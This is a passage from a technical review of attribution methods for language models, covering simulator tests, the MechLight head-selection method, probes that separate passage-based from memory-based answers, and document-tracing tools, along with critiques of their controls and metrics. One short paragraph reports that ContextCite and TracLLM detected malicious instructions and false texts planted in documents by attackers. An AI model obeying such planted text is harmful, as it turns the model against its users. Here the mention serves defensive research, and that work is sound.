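| Top sentence and top word | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 | +3.9 |
| Top word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 | −0.1 |
| Fluent rewriting | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 | +0.6 |
| Justification after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 | +1.6 |
| Chain of thought | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 | +17.9 |
| Random sentence | +4.5 | – | – | – |

The gains from quoting sentences are too large to be noise. For Llama 3, quoting the top sentence corrected 265 of GPT-5-mini's predictions and made 61 correct ones wrong, which gives an interval of about 14 to 20 points for the gain. Naming the top word corrected 58 and made 62 wrong. Quoting three sentences instead of one raised the average gain over the three targets from 13.8 to 16.9 points, while naming three words still had almost no effect.

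Taken at face value, this is the best evidence that an attribution can help predict what a modern generative model will do, as long as it highlights sentences rather than words. Highlighting the top-scoring sentence also worked much better than highlighting a random one, which suggests that MExGen's scores helped.

### Facts about the passage or about the model

According to the paper's main text, the simulator receives a passage, two questions about it and the target's answer to the first question. The prompts in the appendix contain the two questions and the answer but not the passage. According to the appendix, the simulator sees "only" these three things when it gets no explanation. If the prompts are complete, GPT-5-mini had to predict answers to questions about a passage it wasn't given.

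This changes how the gains can be interpreted, because a quoted sentence gives the simulator part of the missing passage, which alone could help it answer the second question. For example, one of the first questions is who patented a high-pressure compound engine in 1805. The top sentence contains Arthur Woolf's name and the fact that he invented a method to reduce heating and cooling in 1804. If the second question were about the 1804 invention, the simulator could copy the answer from the explanation without learning anything about Llama 3.

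The differences between the explanations mostly fit this account. The fluent rewriting for the Woolf question keeps the fact that he patented the engine in 1805, which the question and answer already gave the simulator, but drops the invention of 1804. The rewritings for Llama 3 were on average only about six words shorter than the quoted sentences, yet they produced a tenth of the gain. Justifications after the answer also added little, and they tend to repeat what the question and answer already contain. A single word such as "Arthur" also gives the simulator no new fact.

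A random sentence from the passage, which the prompt wrongly presented as an explanation of the target, still added 4.5 points, about a quarter of the gain from the top sentence. The other 12.4 points depend on which sentence the simulator sees, but they don't necessarily come from information about the model. Two questions about one passage often concern the same sentence, particularly when one is an unanswerable imitation of the other, so the sentence that supports the first answer is more likely than a random one to be relevant to the second question.

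One result doesn't fit this account. The top sentence and top word together supply the same facts as the top sentence alone, but with GPT-5-mini they produced only about half the gain for Llama 3, so adding the word apparently made the explanation worse. With DeepSeek-R1, the two versions produced the same gain, which is consistent with the account.

Hong and Roth investigated a similar question for chains of thought by giving the simulator one model's reasoning and asking it to predict another model's answers:

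| Reasoning written by | Predicting Llama 3 | Predicting Mistral | Predicting Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | +24.0 | +16.3 | +20.1 |
| Mistral | +19.0 | +18.4 | +21.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 | +22.8 | +17.4 | +22.3 |

Llama 3's reasoning added 24.0 points when the simulator predicted Llama 3 itself and an average of 18.2 when it predicted the other two models. The researchers take this as a sign that the reasoning includes some model-specific information. However, Mistral's answers were harder to predict from any reasoning, including its own, so it is fairer to compare different models' reasoning on the same predicted model. In that comparison, a model's own reasoning beat the average of the other two by only 1.3 to 3.1 points. About nine tenths of the gain came from reasoning that any of the three models could have supplied.

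The paper also attributes most of the benefit to information about the task, as its two sample cases illustrate. In one, the second question asks when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Llama 3 and its peers can detect that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, and the chain of thought happens to include this fact. The simulator, which had guessed 1890, correctly switches to predicting that the target will decline to answer.

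In the other case, the question is who supposedly killed Tugh Temür. According to the chain of thought, El Temür supposedly poisoned someone else, Kusala, after a banquet with Tugh Temür. The simulator concludes that this is a trick question with no answer, but the target had answered "El Temür". The explanation led the simulator to the wrong prediction because it helped it answer the question correctly.

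In a further experiment, Hong and Roth gave the simulator the passage. The simulator was a small Qwen model trained to reproduce each target's answers, either alone or together with its explanations. It was tested on the second question, with the passage but no explanation. Compared with training on answers alone, adding top sentences changed accuracy by −1.0 points for Llama 3, 0.0 for Mistral and 0.2 for Qwen 2.5. Adding chains of thought raised it by 15.3 points for Llama 3 and 3.3 for Mistral.

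The gain from sentences disappeared, as expected if they had mainly replaced a missing passage. But this experiment differs in other ways that could also explain the result. The simulator was much smaller, and it had to learn from explanations in advance instead of reading one alongside the question.

The size of the gain depends strongly on the simulator. With the same sentences and the same target, DeepSeek-R1 gained 3.9 points and GPT-5-mini gained 16.9. The two simulators made the same prediction only 29% of the time when they read the top sentence, and they agreed on whether the target would answer at all in 40% of cases. A simulator that can't see the passage must either guess from general knowledge or predict that the target found no answer, and these two seem to have chosen differently. An explanation could therefore raise the score partly by changing how often a simulator guesses.

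Two controls could mostly settle whether a quoted sentence helps by showing what the target relied on or by showing what the passage says. One is to include the passage in every prompt, so that quoting a sentence adds only the information that the target relied on it. The other is to quote the sentence that best matches the first question, chosen without reference to the target. If this sentence helped as much as MExGen's choice, the attribution would add nothing. This matters in practice because people who use a model to answer questions from a document usually have the document and don't need a highlight to learn what it contains.

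Hong and Roth list other limits. They tested only one dataset, SQuAD, and one family of attribution methods. The answers in SQuAD come from the passage, so the results may not hold when a model relies on its memory.

### Making the test harder to bypass

Poché and colleagues recommend including more of the target's errors in the test. If 80% of the items are errors, a simulator that always gives the true label scores 0.2 instead of 0.5, so a simulator would have to predict many of the mistakes to score well. They also recommend tasks that are new or difficult enough that a simulator can't solve them from general knowledge. ALMANACS went further by using questions with no right answer, though a simulator may still share a target's opinions.

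For anonymous labels, they advise comparing every method with an explanation that only names the class. Like the random sentence in Hong and Roth's experiment, this control measures how much a simulator gains from text that doesn't describe the target. A formula with known weights, as in ALMANACS, tests whether the simulator can benefit from a correct explanation. Without this test, an experiment that finds no gain is hard to interpret, because either the explanation or the simulator may be at fault.

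They also advise using several simulators, preferably strong ones, reporting each one's results separately, and giving effect sizes as well as statistical significance. Qwen's gain from attributions was statistically significant but too small to be of much use.

Poché and colleagues caution that larger models may behave differently, because their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and answered without reasoning first, and the tasks were probably familiar from training. A stronger simulator might be better at learning a classifier's quirks from 20 explained examples. It would also be better at solving the task by itself, so the experiment would still need difficult items and controls.

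## Tests where the passage contradicts the model's memory

In Hong and Roth's experiment, a quoted sentence could help the simulator by supplying facts from the passage, whether or not the target model had relied on that sentence. To avoid this ambiguity, Sun and colleagues construct cases in which a model's answer shows whether it came from a passage or from memory. They then test whether a small program can identify the source using only the attribution scores, without any of the words. *Computational Linguistics* published the study in 2026, after a preprint in October 2025. The researchers describe it as the first test of attributions for context use in which the correct result is known.

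### Building cases with a known source

The procedure starts with a memory check. Sun and colleagues put each question to the target model without a passage and treat its answer as its memory. They keep a question only if the answer in the passage contradicts this one. They then arrange the passages in four ways, shown here for the question about Newport County's headquarters:

| Arrangement | What the model reads before the question | Answers compared |
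|---|---|---|
| Conflicting | The club's headquarters are in Ankara | Ankara, Newport |
| Irrelevant | World Wrestling Entertainment's headquarters are in Santiago | Santiago, Newport |
| Double-conflicting | One passage places the club in Ankara, another in Calgary | Ankara, Calgary |
| Mixed | The wrestling passage, then the Ankara passage | Santiago, Ankara |

The researchers also reverse the order of the passages in the last two arrangements to separate the effect of a passage's position from that of its content.

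They next sort the cases by the model's answer. With one passage, they compare cases answered from the passage with cases answered from memory. With two, they compare cases answered from the first passage with those answered from the second. In the irrelevant arrangement, the passage is about a different organisation, so a model that answers "Santiago" has been misled, and every case in the "passage" group is a mistake.

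The questions come from four existing datasets:

| Dataset | Questions about | Cases | Average length of a conflicting passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Capital | Capitals of countries | 55,830 | 38 |
| CounterFact | 5 kinds of fact, such as a person's field of work | 802 | 45 |
| Fakepedia | 45 kinds of fact, such as employers and official languages | 5,348 | 705 |
| ConflictQA | 7 kinds of fact, such as occupations and genres | 1,343 | 593 |

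The paper gives no unit for length, but the unit is almost certainly characters, because one World Capital passage, "The capital of Afghanistan is Valletta", has 38 characters. The "long" passages would then have only about 100 to 120 words. To save computing time, the researchers used at most 2,000 cases per arrangement from each of the two short datasets and 1,000 from each of the long ones.

The five target models are GPT2-XL, two sizes of Pythia and two sizes of Qwen2.5, all released between 2019 and 2024, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Most of the results describe the spread across the 20 combinations of these models with four datasets.

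### MechLight

Sun and colleagues test feature ablation, integrated gradients, the attention weights of one head in the last layer, and their own method, MechLight. MechLight also takes its final scores from the attention weights of a single head, but it chooses that head by its effect on the competition between two answers.

Each attention head adds a list of numbers to a running total, from which the model finally computes the logits. Let *r*ₕ be what head *h* adds at the position where the model is about to answer, and let *W*ₐ be the numbers that the model uses to turn the total into the logit of answer *a*. The head's direct contribution to that logit is

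logitₕ(*a*) = *W*ₐ · *r*ₕ

MechLight computes this contribution for both candidate answers and subtracts one from the other:

*S*ₕ = logitₕ(passage answer) − logitₕ(memory answer)

Here are three invented heads:

| Head | Added to "Ankara" | Added to "Newport" | *S*ₕ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| B | 2.5 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| C | −0.2 | 1.1 | −1.3 |

Head B adds almost as much to "Newport" as to "Ankara", so it hardly affects which one the model answers. A method based only on the model's answer would still choose head B, because it adds the most to "Ankara". MechLight selects head A, which has the highest *S*ₕ, if the model answered "Ankara", and head C, which has the lowest, if it answered "Newport". It searches the heads in every layer, 1,200 in GPT2-XL.

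The last step scores each token by the attention weight that the selected head gives it when the model answers. For example, if head A puts 0.6 of its attention on "Ankara" and 0.1 on "Turkey", their scores are 0.6 and 0.1.

The procedure takes little compute, but Sun and colleagues acknowledge that it has the general limits of attention weights. Later layers can also cancel what a head adds, so its direct contribution may differ from its eventual effect. Switching heads off one at a time would measure their effects more directly but take much more compute.

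### A probe that reads scores without words

The simulator in this study is a probe, a small program that predicts the source of the answer from the five highest scores among the passage's tokens. It is not given the words or the answer. When there are two passages, it receives five scores from each.

Suppose the top five scores are 0.41, 0.17, 0.12, 0.04 and 0.03 in one case and 0.06, 0.05, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.04 in another. The probe might learn to associate a few high scores with answers from the passage, and low, even scores with answers from memory. A person usually sees the highlighted words without their scores, so the probe's success doesn't show that people would succeed too.

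Sun and colleagues measure the probe's information in two ways. Normalised mutual information is the share of the uncertainty about the source that the scores remove. If *Y* is the source, *X* the scores and *H* the uncertainty in bits,

normalised information = [*H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*)] / *H*(*Y*)

With two equally common sources, *H*(*Y*) is 1 bit. Suppose the scores fall into two patterns, and the answer comes from the passage in 80% of cases with the first pattern and from memory in 80% of cases with the second. The remaining uncertainty is then 0.72 bits, so the scores remove 28% of the original uncertainty.

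To estimate the remaining uncertainty, the researchers find the five other cases with the most similar scores to each case and count how many of those the model answered from the passage. If it answered four of the five that way, they treat the probability that it used the passage as 80%, which again leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty. They then average the uncertainty over all cases.

The other measure, prequential code length, comes from a network that predicts the sources in sequence and learns as it goes. Each prediction costs more bits the less probability the network gave to the true source:

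code length = −(1/*N*) Σₜ log₂ *p*ₜ₋₁(*y*ₜ | *x*ₜ)

The subscript *t* − 1 means that the network has learned only from earlier cases. Suppose it gives the true source probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 in four successive cases. The losses are 1, 1, 0.32 and 0.15 bits, an average of 0.62. Lower is better, and always answering 50% would give a loss of 1 bit per case. A confident mistake gives a large loss, such as 3.3 bits when the network gives the true source a probability of 0.1.

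The researchers first train a two-layer network on 10% of the cases, then update it in batches of ten. They average the result over ten random orders. They added this measure because mutual information doesn't penalize overfitting, which proved very important.

A third measure, the rank margin, looks at the ranking of tokens instead. It takes the average rank of the passage's tokens among the top five, where 1 is the highest, and compares groups of cases:

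margin = average rank when the model used memory − average rank when it used the passage

If passage tokens have an average rank of 3.6 when the model did not use the passage and 2.4 when it did, the margin is 1.2. A positive margin means passage tokens rank higher when the model used the passage. As written, the definition doesn't account for how many of the top five tokens belong to the passage. A single passage token in first place has an average rank of 1, which counts as better than the average rank of 3 when all five tokens come from the passage.

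### Passage or memory

The rank margins were mostly positive but small. MechLight had positive margins in more combinations of model and dataset than any other method. Ablation's margins were also often positive, but they varied the most, and some were clearly negative. The margins for integrated gradients and attention were close to zero and often negative.

The probe gave a similar ranking. When the passage contradicted the model's memory, ablation scores removed about 19.8% of the uncertainty about the source in the middle of the range of combinations, and MechLight scores removed about 16.5%. Integrated gradients and attention removed about 9%. A predictor that is always equally confident and chooses between two equally common sources would be right about 76% of the time if it removed 20% of the uncertainty, and about 67% of the time if it removed 9%.

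Taken at face value, even the better scores mean a user would be wrong about the source in roughly one case out of four. Sun and colleagues conclude that MechLight is the best method overall because it was more consistent than ablation and did better with irrelevant passages. In their own results, however, ablation did better with conflicting passages.

They suggest several reasons for ablation's instability besides the unusual text that padding creates. Replacing one token can change the answer abruptly. The attributions also explain only the logit of the answer's first token, which gives little information when the answer is a name such as "John Bruno". When many tokens have almost the same effect, tiny differences determine which five rank highest.

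### Which of two passages

When the model had two passages to draw on, MechLight scores removed 24.9% of the uncertainty about which one it had used, and ablation scores removed 17.9%. Integrated gradients and attention again left most of the uncertainty. The results were similar for double-conflicting and mixed passages, and after the researchers reversed the order of the passages.

When a case has two passages, the tokens of the passage the model used can also be compared with those of the other passage. Every method did worse on this comparison, and none had positive margins throughout. All four had a position bias in the longer datasets. Ablation and integrated gradients favoured the later passage, which is nearer the question, so their margins became negative when the answer came from the first. Attention and MechLight favoured the earlier passage and failed when the answer came from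 the second.

An invented example shows how scores can separate the groups and still mislead a reader about individual cases:

| Passage the model used | Average rank of passage 1's tokens | Average rank of passage 2's tokens | Margin within the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage 1 | 3.5 | 2.0 | −1.5 |
| Passage 2 | 4.0 | 1.5 | +2.5 |

Each passage ranks 0.5 higher when the model used it than when it didn't, so both group margins are positive. But passage 2 always ranks above passage 1, so a reader who assumes that the higher-ranked passage is the source will be wrong every time the model used passage 1. A probe trained on hundreds of labelled cases can learn to correct for this bias. A person would have to know in advance about the bias and its direction, which depends on the attribution method.

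The biases persisted when the passages changed places, so they follow position, not content. They could come from the models or from the methods, and Sun discusses both possibilities in a thesis that reprints the study. Language models are known to use evidence differently depending on its position in the prompt, and the biases were strongest in the Pythia models. Sun mentions rotary position encoding, a common way of representing the distance between tokens, as a possible contributor, but it can't fully explain the biases because the Qwen2.5 models also use it.

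The methods probably contribute too. They explained the same answers from the same models, so a model preference for early or late text wouldn't by itself make two methods favor early text and the other two late text. The methods split by what they measure. Ablation and integrated gradients estimate how the answer's logit responds to changes in the input, while attention and MechLight record where a head attends. A model could direct much of its attention to early text and still be more sensitive to changes in late text. Both measurements would then be accurate, but neither would reliably identify the passage that supplied the answer.

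### Finding the answer in the passage

A user who knows that an answer came from a passage may still want to find it there. The reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the answer token's position in the ranking, measures how well the ranking helps with this. If the answer token ranks first, second and tenth in three cases, the reciprocal ranks are 1, 0.5 and 0.1, with a mean of 0.53. The researchers calculate the reciprocal rank only for cases where the model took its answer from the passage.

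| Method | One conflicting passage | Two conflicting passages |
|---|---|---|
| MechLight | 0.345 | 0.526 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.310 | 0.436 |
| Ablation | 0.175 | Highly variable |
| Attention | 0.147 | 0.162 |

The first column gives medians across combinations of model and dataset, except for attention, where it gives a mean. The second column gives means. The table therefore doesn't show that a second passage makes the answer easier to find.

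Sun reads the two best medians as a sign that the answer token is often among the top three. A mean reciprocal rank of 0.345 is compatible with that, but the mean would be about the same if the answer token came first in 34% of cases and 200th in the rest.

Chance also accounts for part of these values. In a random order of *n* tokens, the expected reciprocal rank of any one token is

(1 + ½ + … + 1/*n*) / *n*

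Random scores would reach 0.18 for 20 tokens, roughly the length of a World Capital passage with its question, and 0.04 for 150 tokens. Their average over two short and two long datasets would be about 0.1, so attention did only slightly better than random.

Integrated gradients were second best at locating the answer but among the worst at showing whether the model had used the passage. The highlighter that ignores the model and always marks the last city in the passage would show a similar pattern. It would mark "Ankara" whenever the model had copied it, for a reciprocal rank of 1, but also whenever the model had answered from memory. Integrated gradients may have a milder form of the same fault. They can still be somewhat useful to someone who already knows that the answer came from the passage, so Sun's conclusion that they have no value for making context use transparent seems too strong.

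To see what goes wrong, Sun examined 50 failures from each dataset, all of them cases where the model copied the passage's answer but none of the top five tokens matched it. Three patterns recurred:

- In about a third of the failures with short passages, the highlights fell on punctuation and words such as "The" or "Fact".
- In about half of the failures in ConflictQA and a third of those in Fakepedia, they fell on words near the answer. For a passage about the "Veteran producer and studio head Dore Schary", the description received the highlights and the name did not.
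- In about half of the failures in World Capital and ConflictQA, and a quarter of those in the other two datasets, they fell on the question.

Some of these failures are more serious for a human reader than others. A reader who sees "studio head" highlighted will probably notice the name beside it, even though the measure counts this as a miss. Highlights on "What is the capital of" don't help the reader in this way.

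### The effect of length

Every method had trouble with longer passages. In ConflictQA, none reliably placed the answer token among the top ten. Ablation also failed to do so in Fakepedia, and position biases were worst in these two datasets.

The study doesn't vary length alone, so it is unclear how much of this is due to length. The short datasets consist of single templated sentences, and the long ones of whole paragraphs. Paragraphs are more likely to repeat or paraphrase the answer, which lowers the ablation score of each mention. In addition, many answers in ConflictQA are personal names, and explaining only the first token of a name is a poor choice.

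Even so, the finding is discouraging for practical use. If 120 words cause difficulty, there is little reason to expect the same methods to work on prompts that contain several full documents. Simple test material can also make a method look better than it is. *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested techniques for changing how models use supplied text, and many looked better on simple synthetic datasets than on realistic ones. *CUB* didn't test attributions, but World Capital is also a simple synthetic dataset.

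Sun adds that much larger models, or models trained to follow instructions, may use passages differently. If such models use many attention heads at once to gather an answer, a method that shows only one head will miss more of the process.

### High deletion scores without information about the source

Sun and colleagues also ran the usual deletion tests on two of the models and two of the datasets. Here are the comprehensiveness scores for one conflicting passage, where higher is better:

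| Method | World Capital, Qwen2.5-7B | World Capital, Pythia-6.9B | Fakepedia, Qwen2.5-7B | Fakepedia, Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 122.7 | 113.6 | 843.7 | 815.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 118.0 | 114.5 | 834.6 | 811.1 |
| Attention | 127.9 | 96.4 | 849.1 | 614.1 |
| MechLight | 119.3 | 104.2 | 819.0 | 691.1 |

Attention had the best score for Qwen on both datasets, although it was nearly useless for identifying the source. It had the worst score for Pythia. MechLight, which was the best overall at identifying the source, scored below integrated gradients in seven of the eight comparisons that include the double-conflicting arrangement. The researchers say it is surprising that integrated gradients and attention do well on deletion tests but badly at identifying the source. They also cite the success of ablation and MechLight as evidence that faithfulness and usefulness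 are linked, but the table provides little evidence for that link.

The size of the scores is a reason for caution. By the stated formula, each score is an average fall in the logarithm of the answer's probability. A fall of 849 would mean dividing the probability by e⁸⁴⁹, which is not credible for a short answer. The scores also grow almost in proportion to the input. When a second passage doubles the text in Fakepedia, ablation's score for Qwen rises from 843.7 to 1,690.2. In World Capital, where the question makes up about half of the input, adding a second passage raises the score by half. The paper doesn't discuss the scale, but this pattern suggests that the calculation may have covered the probability of the entire text. If so, the table doesn't show how much the highlighted words mattered for the answer.

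### What the measure gives for random scores

The probe's percentages need to be compared with the result for scores that contain no information, which the paper doesn't report. For normalised mutual information, readers can calculate that result from the stated procedure.

Suppose half of the answers came from the passage and the attribution scores are random. A case's five nearest neighbours are then an arbitrary selection, and each has an even chance of having been answered from the passage. The number answered from the passage follows the same distribution as the number of heads in five coin tosses:

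| Neighbours answered from the passage | Probability | Estimated remaining uncertainty (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 2/32 | 0 |
| 1 or 4 | 10/32 | 0.722 |
| 2 or 3 | 20/32 | 0.971 |

The average is 0.832 bits. The true remaining uncertainty is 1 bit because the scores are worthless, but this estimate makes them appear to remove 17% of it. Five neighbours are too few to give an even split, so chance imbalances lower the estimate.

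Against this baseline, MechLight's score of 16.5% for passage or memory would be no better than noise, and ablation's 19.8% would be barely better. But integrated gradients and attention, at about 9%, would be far worse than noise, which makes no sense. With hundreds of cases per dataset, chance variation is much too small to explain such a low score.

It is therefore unclear which measure the percentages represent. The wording suggests mutual information, since Sun and colleagues explain just before giving the figures that a value of 0.20 corresponds to a 20% reduction in uncertainty. But the figures don't seem to fit mutual information calculated with five neighbours, as the paper describes. The calculation may have used more neighbours; with ten, random scores would give about 8%. Or the percentages may come from the code length, which has no such upward bias because the network has to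 make each prediction before it learns the source.

Ablation and MechLight contain some information about the source whether the researchers used ten neighbours or the code length. Integrated gradients and attention contain some if the researchers used the code length, but almost none if they used ten neighbours. The ranking of the methods is more reliable than the percentages, because all four explain the same answers and share any baseline.

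The researchers could settle the matter by shuffling the sources among the cases, to remove any connection with the scores, and repeating the calculation. The paper reports neither this control nor one with random scores.

Comparisons between arrangements are more doubtful, because the baseline also depends on how often models use each source. If 90% of the answers have the same source, the total uncertainty is only 0.47 bits, and the five-neighbour procedure estimates that random scores remove 33% of it. The code length also gets shorter, because always giving the common source a probability of 90% takes 0.47 bits per case instead of 1.

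All four methods did better on both measures with irrelevant passages than with conflicting ones. Sun and colleagues infer that explanations reveal context use more effectively when the passage is off-topic. But even worthless scores could show this improvement if models answered mostly from one source, for example if they usually disregarded the irrelevant passages. The paper doesn't give the number of cases answered from each source, so we can't tell whether this happened. The rank margins, which don't have this bias, also improved, so part of the improvement may be real.

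### How MechLight could give away the source

MechLight has a separate problem that Sun and colleagues don't raise. It uses one rule to choose a head when the model answered from the passage and the opposite rule when it answered from memory. The scores given to the probe therefore depend partly on the source it has to predict, which is a form of label leakage.

The example of the three invented heads shows how this could inflate the results. Suppose that, whatever the model answers, head A puts half of its attention on one passage token and head C spreads its attention evenly. Neither pattern contains any information about the source. But MechLight shows head A for every "Ankara" and head C for every "Newport", so a probe could recover the source perfectly by checking whether the highest score is near 0.5.

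All the methods use the model's answer, because they explain that answer's logit. This is legitimate when explaining a known answer. MechLight also uses both candidate answers, and searches hundreds of heads for the head that most favours the one the model gave. With so many heads to choose from, it may find one that attends to the right passage but had little effect on the answer.

The leak is possible, but nobody appears to have measured it. One test would identify two heads in every case, the one that most favours the passage's answer and the one that most favours the memory answer, and give the probe both sets of scores without revealing which answer the model chose. If the probe still identified the source, the heads' attention would have to differ between the two kinds of case. Another test would use the same head in every case. Until someone runs such controls, MechLight's lead over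 ablation on two passages (24.9% against 17.9%) is weak evidence that it is the better guide.

### What the answer already reveals

In all of these cases, a user can tell the source from the answer, as the researchers do, and so wouldn't need an attribution. The probe left most of the uncertainty unresolved only because it wasn't given the answer.

The experiment is still useful for checking the methods against known sources. A method that can't distinguish two sources when we know which one the model used deserves little trust when we don't, and integrated gradients and attention did badly on this test. Ablation and MechLight did better, but that doesn't show they would work when the answer doesn't reveal its source. A probe may have learned to distinguish explanations of "Ankara" from explanations of "Newport", which a user would never need, rather than a general difference between copying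 and remembering.

Sun chose contradictory passages because they make it possible to identify the source of an answer, and notes that no comparable standard exists for passages that agree with the model's memory. MechLight can't run on such passages in its present form because the passage and the memory supply the same answer, which makes the two logit contributions identical and *S*ₕ 0 for every head.

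## Tests where the passage repeats what the model knows

Unlike MechLight, methods that remove text can run when the passage and the model's memory agree. But a low score could then mean either that the text was irrelevant or that the model had already learned the fact.

### Why a low score is ambiguous

Suppose a model is given a two-sentence passage and has to name the capital of Turkey. Sentence A gives the capital as Ankara, and sentence B describes the weather. The table uses invented probabilities to compare a model that knows the capital with one that doesn't.

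| | Model that knows the fact | Model that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Ankara" with both sentences | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Without sentence A | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Without sentence B | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Ablation score of A (fall in log-probability) | 0.04 | 3.90 |
| Ablation score of B | 0 | 0 |

For the first model, the sentence that states the answer scores almost as low as the one about the weather. No better measurement would change this, because a probability can't exceed 1. If *x*∖*s* is the input without sentence *s*, then

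log *p*(*a* | *x*) − log *p*(*a* | *x*∖*s*) ≤ −log *p*(*a* | *x*∖*s*)

When the model gives the answer a probability of 0.95 without the sentence, the sentence can't score more than 0.05.

The problem is milder if the method explains log-odds, log[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. On that scale, sentence A scores 1.65 for the first model and 8.49 for the second, so knowing the fact cuts its score to about a fifth instead of a hundredth. But if the sentence doesn't change the model's confidence, it scores 0 on either scale.

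A score near 0 correctly measures the effect of deleting the sentence, since the model would have given the same answer without it. But the score doesn't show whether the model copied "Ankara" from the passage or recalled it from memory and ignored the passage, because deleting the sentence leaves the answer unchanged in both cases. This is like the earlier example where either of two tokens is enough, with memory in place of the second token.

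Shapley values could tell redundant tokens from irrelevant ones because they measured the effect of each token with the other one missing. That doesn't work here, because removing text doesn't remove the model's memory. Suppose the score is 1 if the model answers "Ankara" and 0 otherwise. A model that has memorized the capital scores 1 with any set of sentences, including none, so adding sentence A never changes the score and its Shapley value is 0. More generally, the values add up to the difference between the output with the whole passage and the output with no passage. The model has its memory in both cases, so the values leave out everything that memory could have supplied without the passage.

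The result changes if an experimenter can switch the memory off and treat it as another player:

| Method | Sentence A | Sentence B | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation or Shapley values, memory always on | 0 | 0 | – |
| Ablation, memory removable | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values, memory removable | ½ | 0 | ½ |

Sentence A comes before memory in half of the possible orders, and in those orders it raises the score from 0 to 1. Its value is therefore ½, which distinguishes it from sentence B. This value shows that either sentence A or memory would have been enough, but not which one the model used for this answer.

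### Four methods for tracing an answer to a document

Several recent methods apply attribution to the documents that people give a model along with a question. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) adapts LIME. The method deletes sentences at random, half of them on average, measures the log-odds of the original answer, and repeats this at least 32 times. It then fits a linear formula that gives many sentences a weight of 0. Cohen-Wang and colleagues write in their introduction that if a model answers from memory, the method would show this by attributing the answer to nothing in the document. They also acknowledge in an appendix that a sentence that supports the answer can get a low score if the model already knows the fact.

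They defend such scores by distinguishing two kinds of attribution. Contributive attribution finds the text that caused the model to give an answer, and corroborative attribution finds text that supports the answer, whether or not the model used it. ContextCite is meant to be contributive, so the low score is legitimate by that standard. Someone checking the answer would still want the supporting sentence, though.

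AttriBoT, by Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), speeds up feature ablation on sentences or paragraphs. It reuses computations that a deletion doesn't affect, scores paragraphs before sentences, and can use a smaller model from the same family for the scoring. Together these shortcuts can make ablation more than 300 times faster. The small models' scores correlated well with those of a 70-billion-parameter model, but the substitution seems risky for facts that only the large model knows. The small model would give the supporting sentence a high score, although the large model could answer without it.

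*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) searches a long input for the *K* most influential texts. It divides the texts into 2*K* groups, scores each group, keeps the best *K*, splits those and repeats. With 200 texts and a *K* of 5, it scores about 60 groups instead of each of the 200 texts. The method can score each group in several ways and use the highest score. One score is the answer's probability when the model sees only that group, which detects two sentences that are each sufficient for the answer. This score doesn't help when the model already knows the answer, because the probability is then high for every group, even an irrelevant one.

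TokenShapley (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) stores every token of the document with a numerical representation of the text before it. To explain a token of the answer, it finds the stored entries whose preceding text is most similar to the text before that token. It then uses these entries to predict the token, giving more weight to the more similar ones. Shapley values divide the credit for a correct prediction among the document's tokens. The calculation doesn't use the model's probability for the answer, so "Ankara" in the passage can score highly even if the model recalled the capital from memory. The method's typical error is therefore to credit text that the model didn't need, which is the opposite of ablation's typical error.

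The methods that remove text do well in the easy cases, where the text leads the model to an answer it wouldn't give from memory, such as one chosen by an attacker. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted malicious instructions in documents, ContextCite ranked the instructions as the most influential text more than 95% of the time. Wang and colleagues report that TracLLM found 89% of the false texts inserted by one kind of attack.

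### Teaching a model the facts first

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested the harder cases by controlling what the models knew. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Qwen3 on a collection of cybersecurity documents. On multiple-choice questions asked without any passage, fine-tuning raised Llama's accuracy from 42.2% to 76.6% and the smaller Qwen's from 53.8% to 96.8%.

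Their dataset has 1,987 questions, each with a document made of six segments. Three segments come from the training documents (known segments) and three from documents the researchers held back (new segments). GPT-4o rated candidate passages for relevance, then joined the six selected ones into continuous prose and kept track of where each began.

The researchers use four measures:

- The first concerns the top one, two or three segments. It asks what share of the accuracy gained from the full document remains when the original model sees only those segments, and what share disappears without them, and takes the geometric mean of the two.
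- The second is the rank-biased overlap between a method's rankings of the segments before and after fine-tuning.
- The third is the harmonic mean of the first two.
- The fourth, source separation precision, is the share of segments that a method correctly labels as known or new.

The first three number columns below give the overlap between rankings. The last column gives the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing random sets of text. It uses a different dataset, TyDi QA, which has questions about Wikipedia articles.

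| Method | Overlap, Llama 3 8B | Overlap, Qwen3 8B | Overlap, Qwen3 32B | Prediction of deletion effects, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.64 |

Some overlap is expected by chance. Two random orders of six segments share, on average, one sixth of their top one, two sixths of their top two and so on, so their expected overlap is about 0.33 with the weights used here. After fine-tuning, the rankings by AttriBoT and TracLLM for the two smaller models were therefore almost unrelated to the earlier ones.

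Source separation was no better. The highest result was 0.52, for TokenShapley on Llama, and guessing would give 0.5. ContextCite also stayed near 0.5, although its scores had predicted the effects of deletion almost perfectly on TyDi QA. Both results could occur even on the same dataset. A rank correlation depends only on the order of the effects, so it can be high when every effect is tiny. Accurate predictions of what deletion does also may not show what the model remembers.

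The clearest support for the redundancy argument is the change in the size of the scores after fine-tuning. Scores from the three methods that use the answer's probability fell, while those from TokenShapley hardly changed. This is what one would expect if new knowledge had made the segments less necessary.

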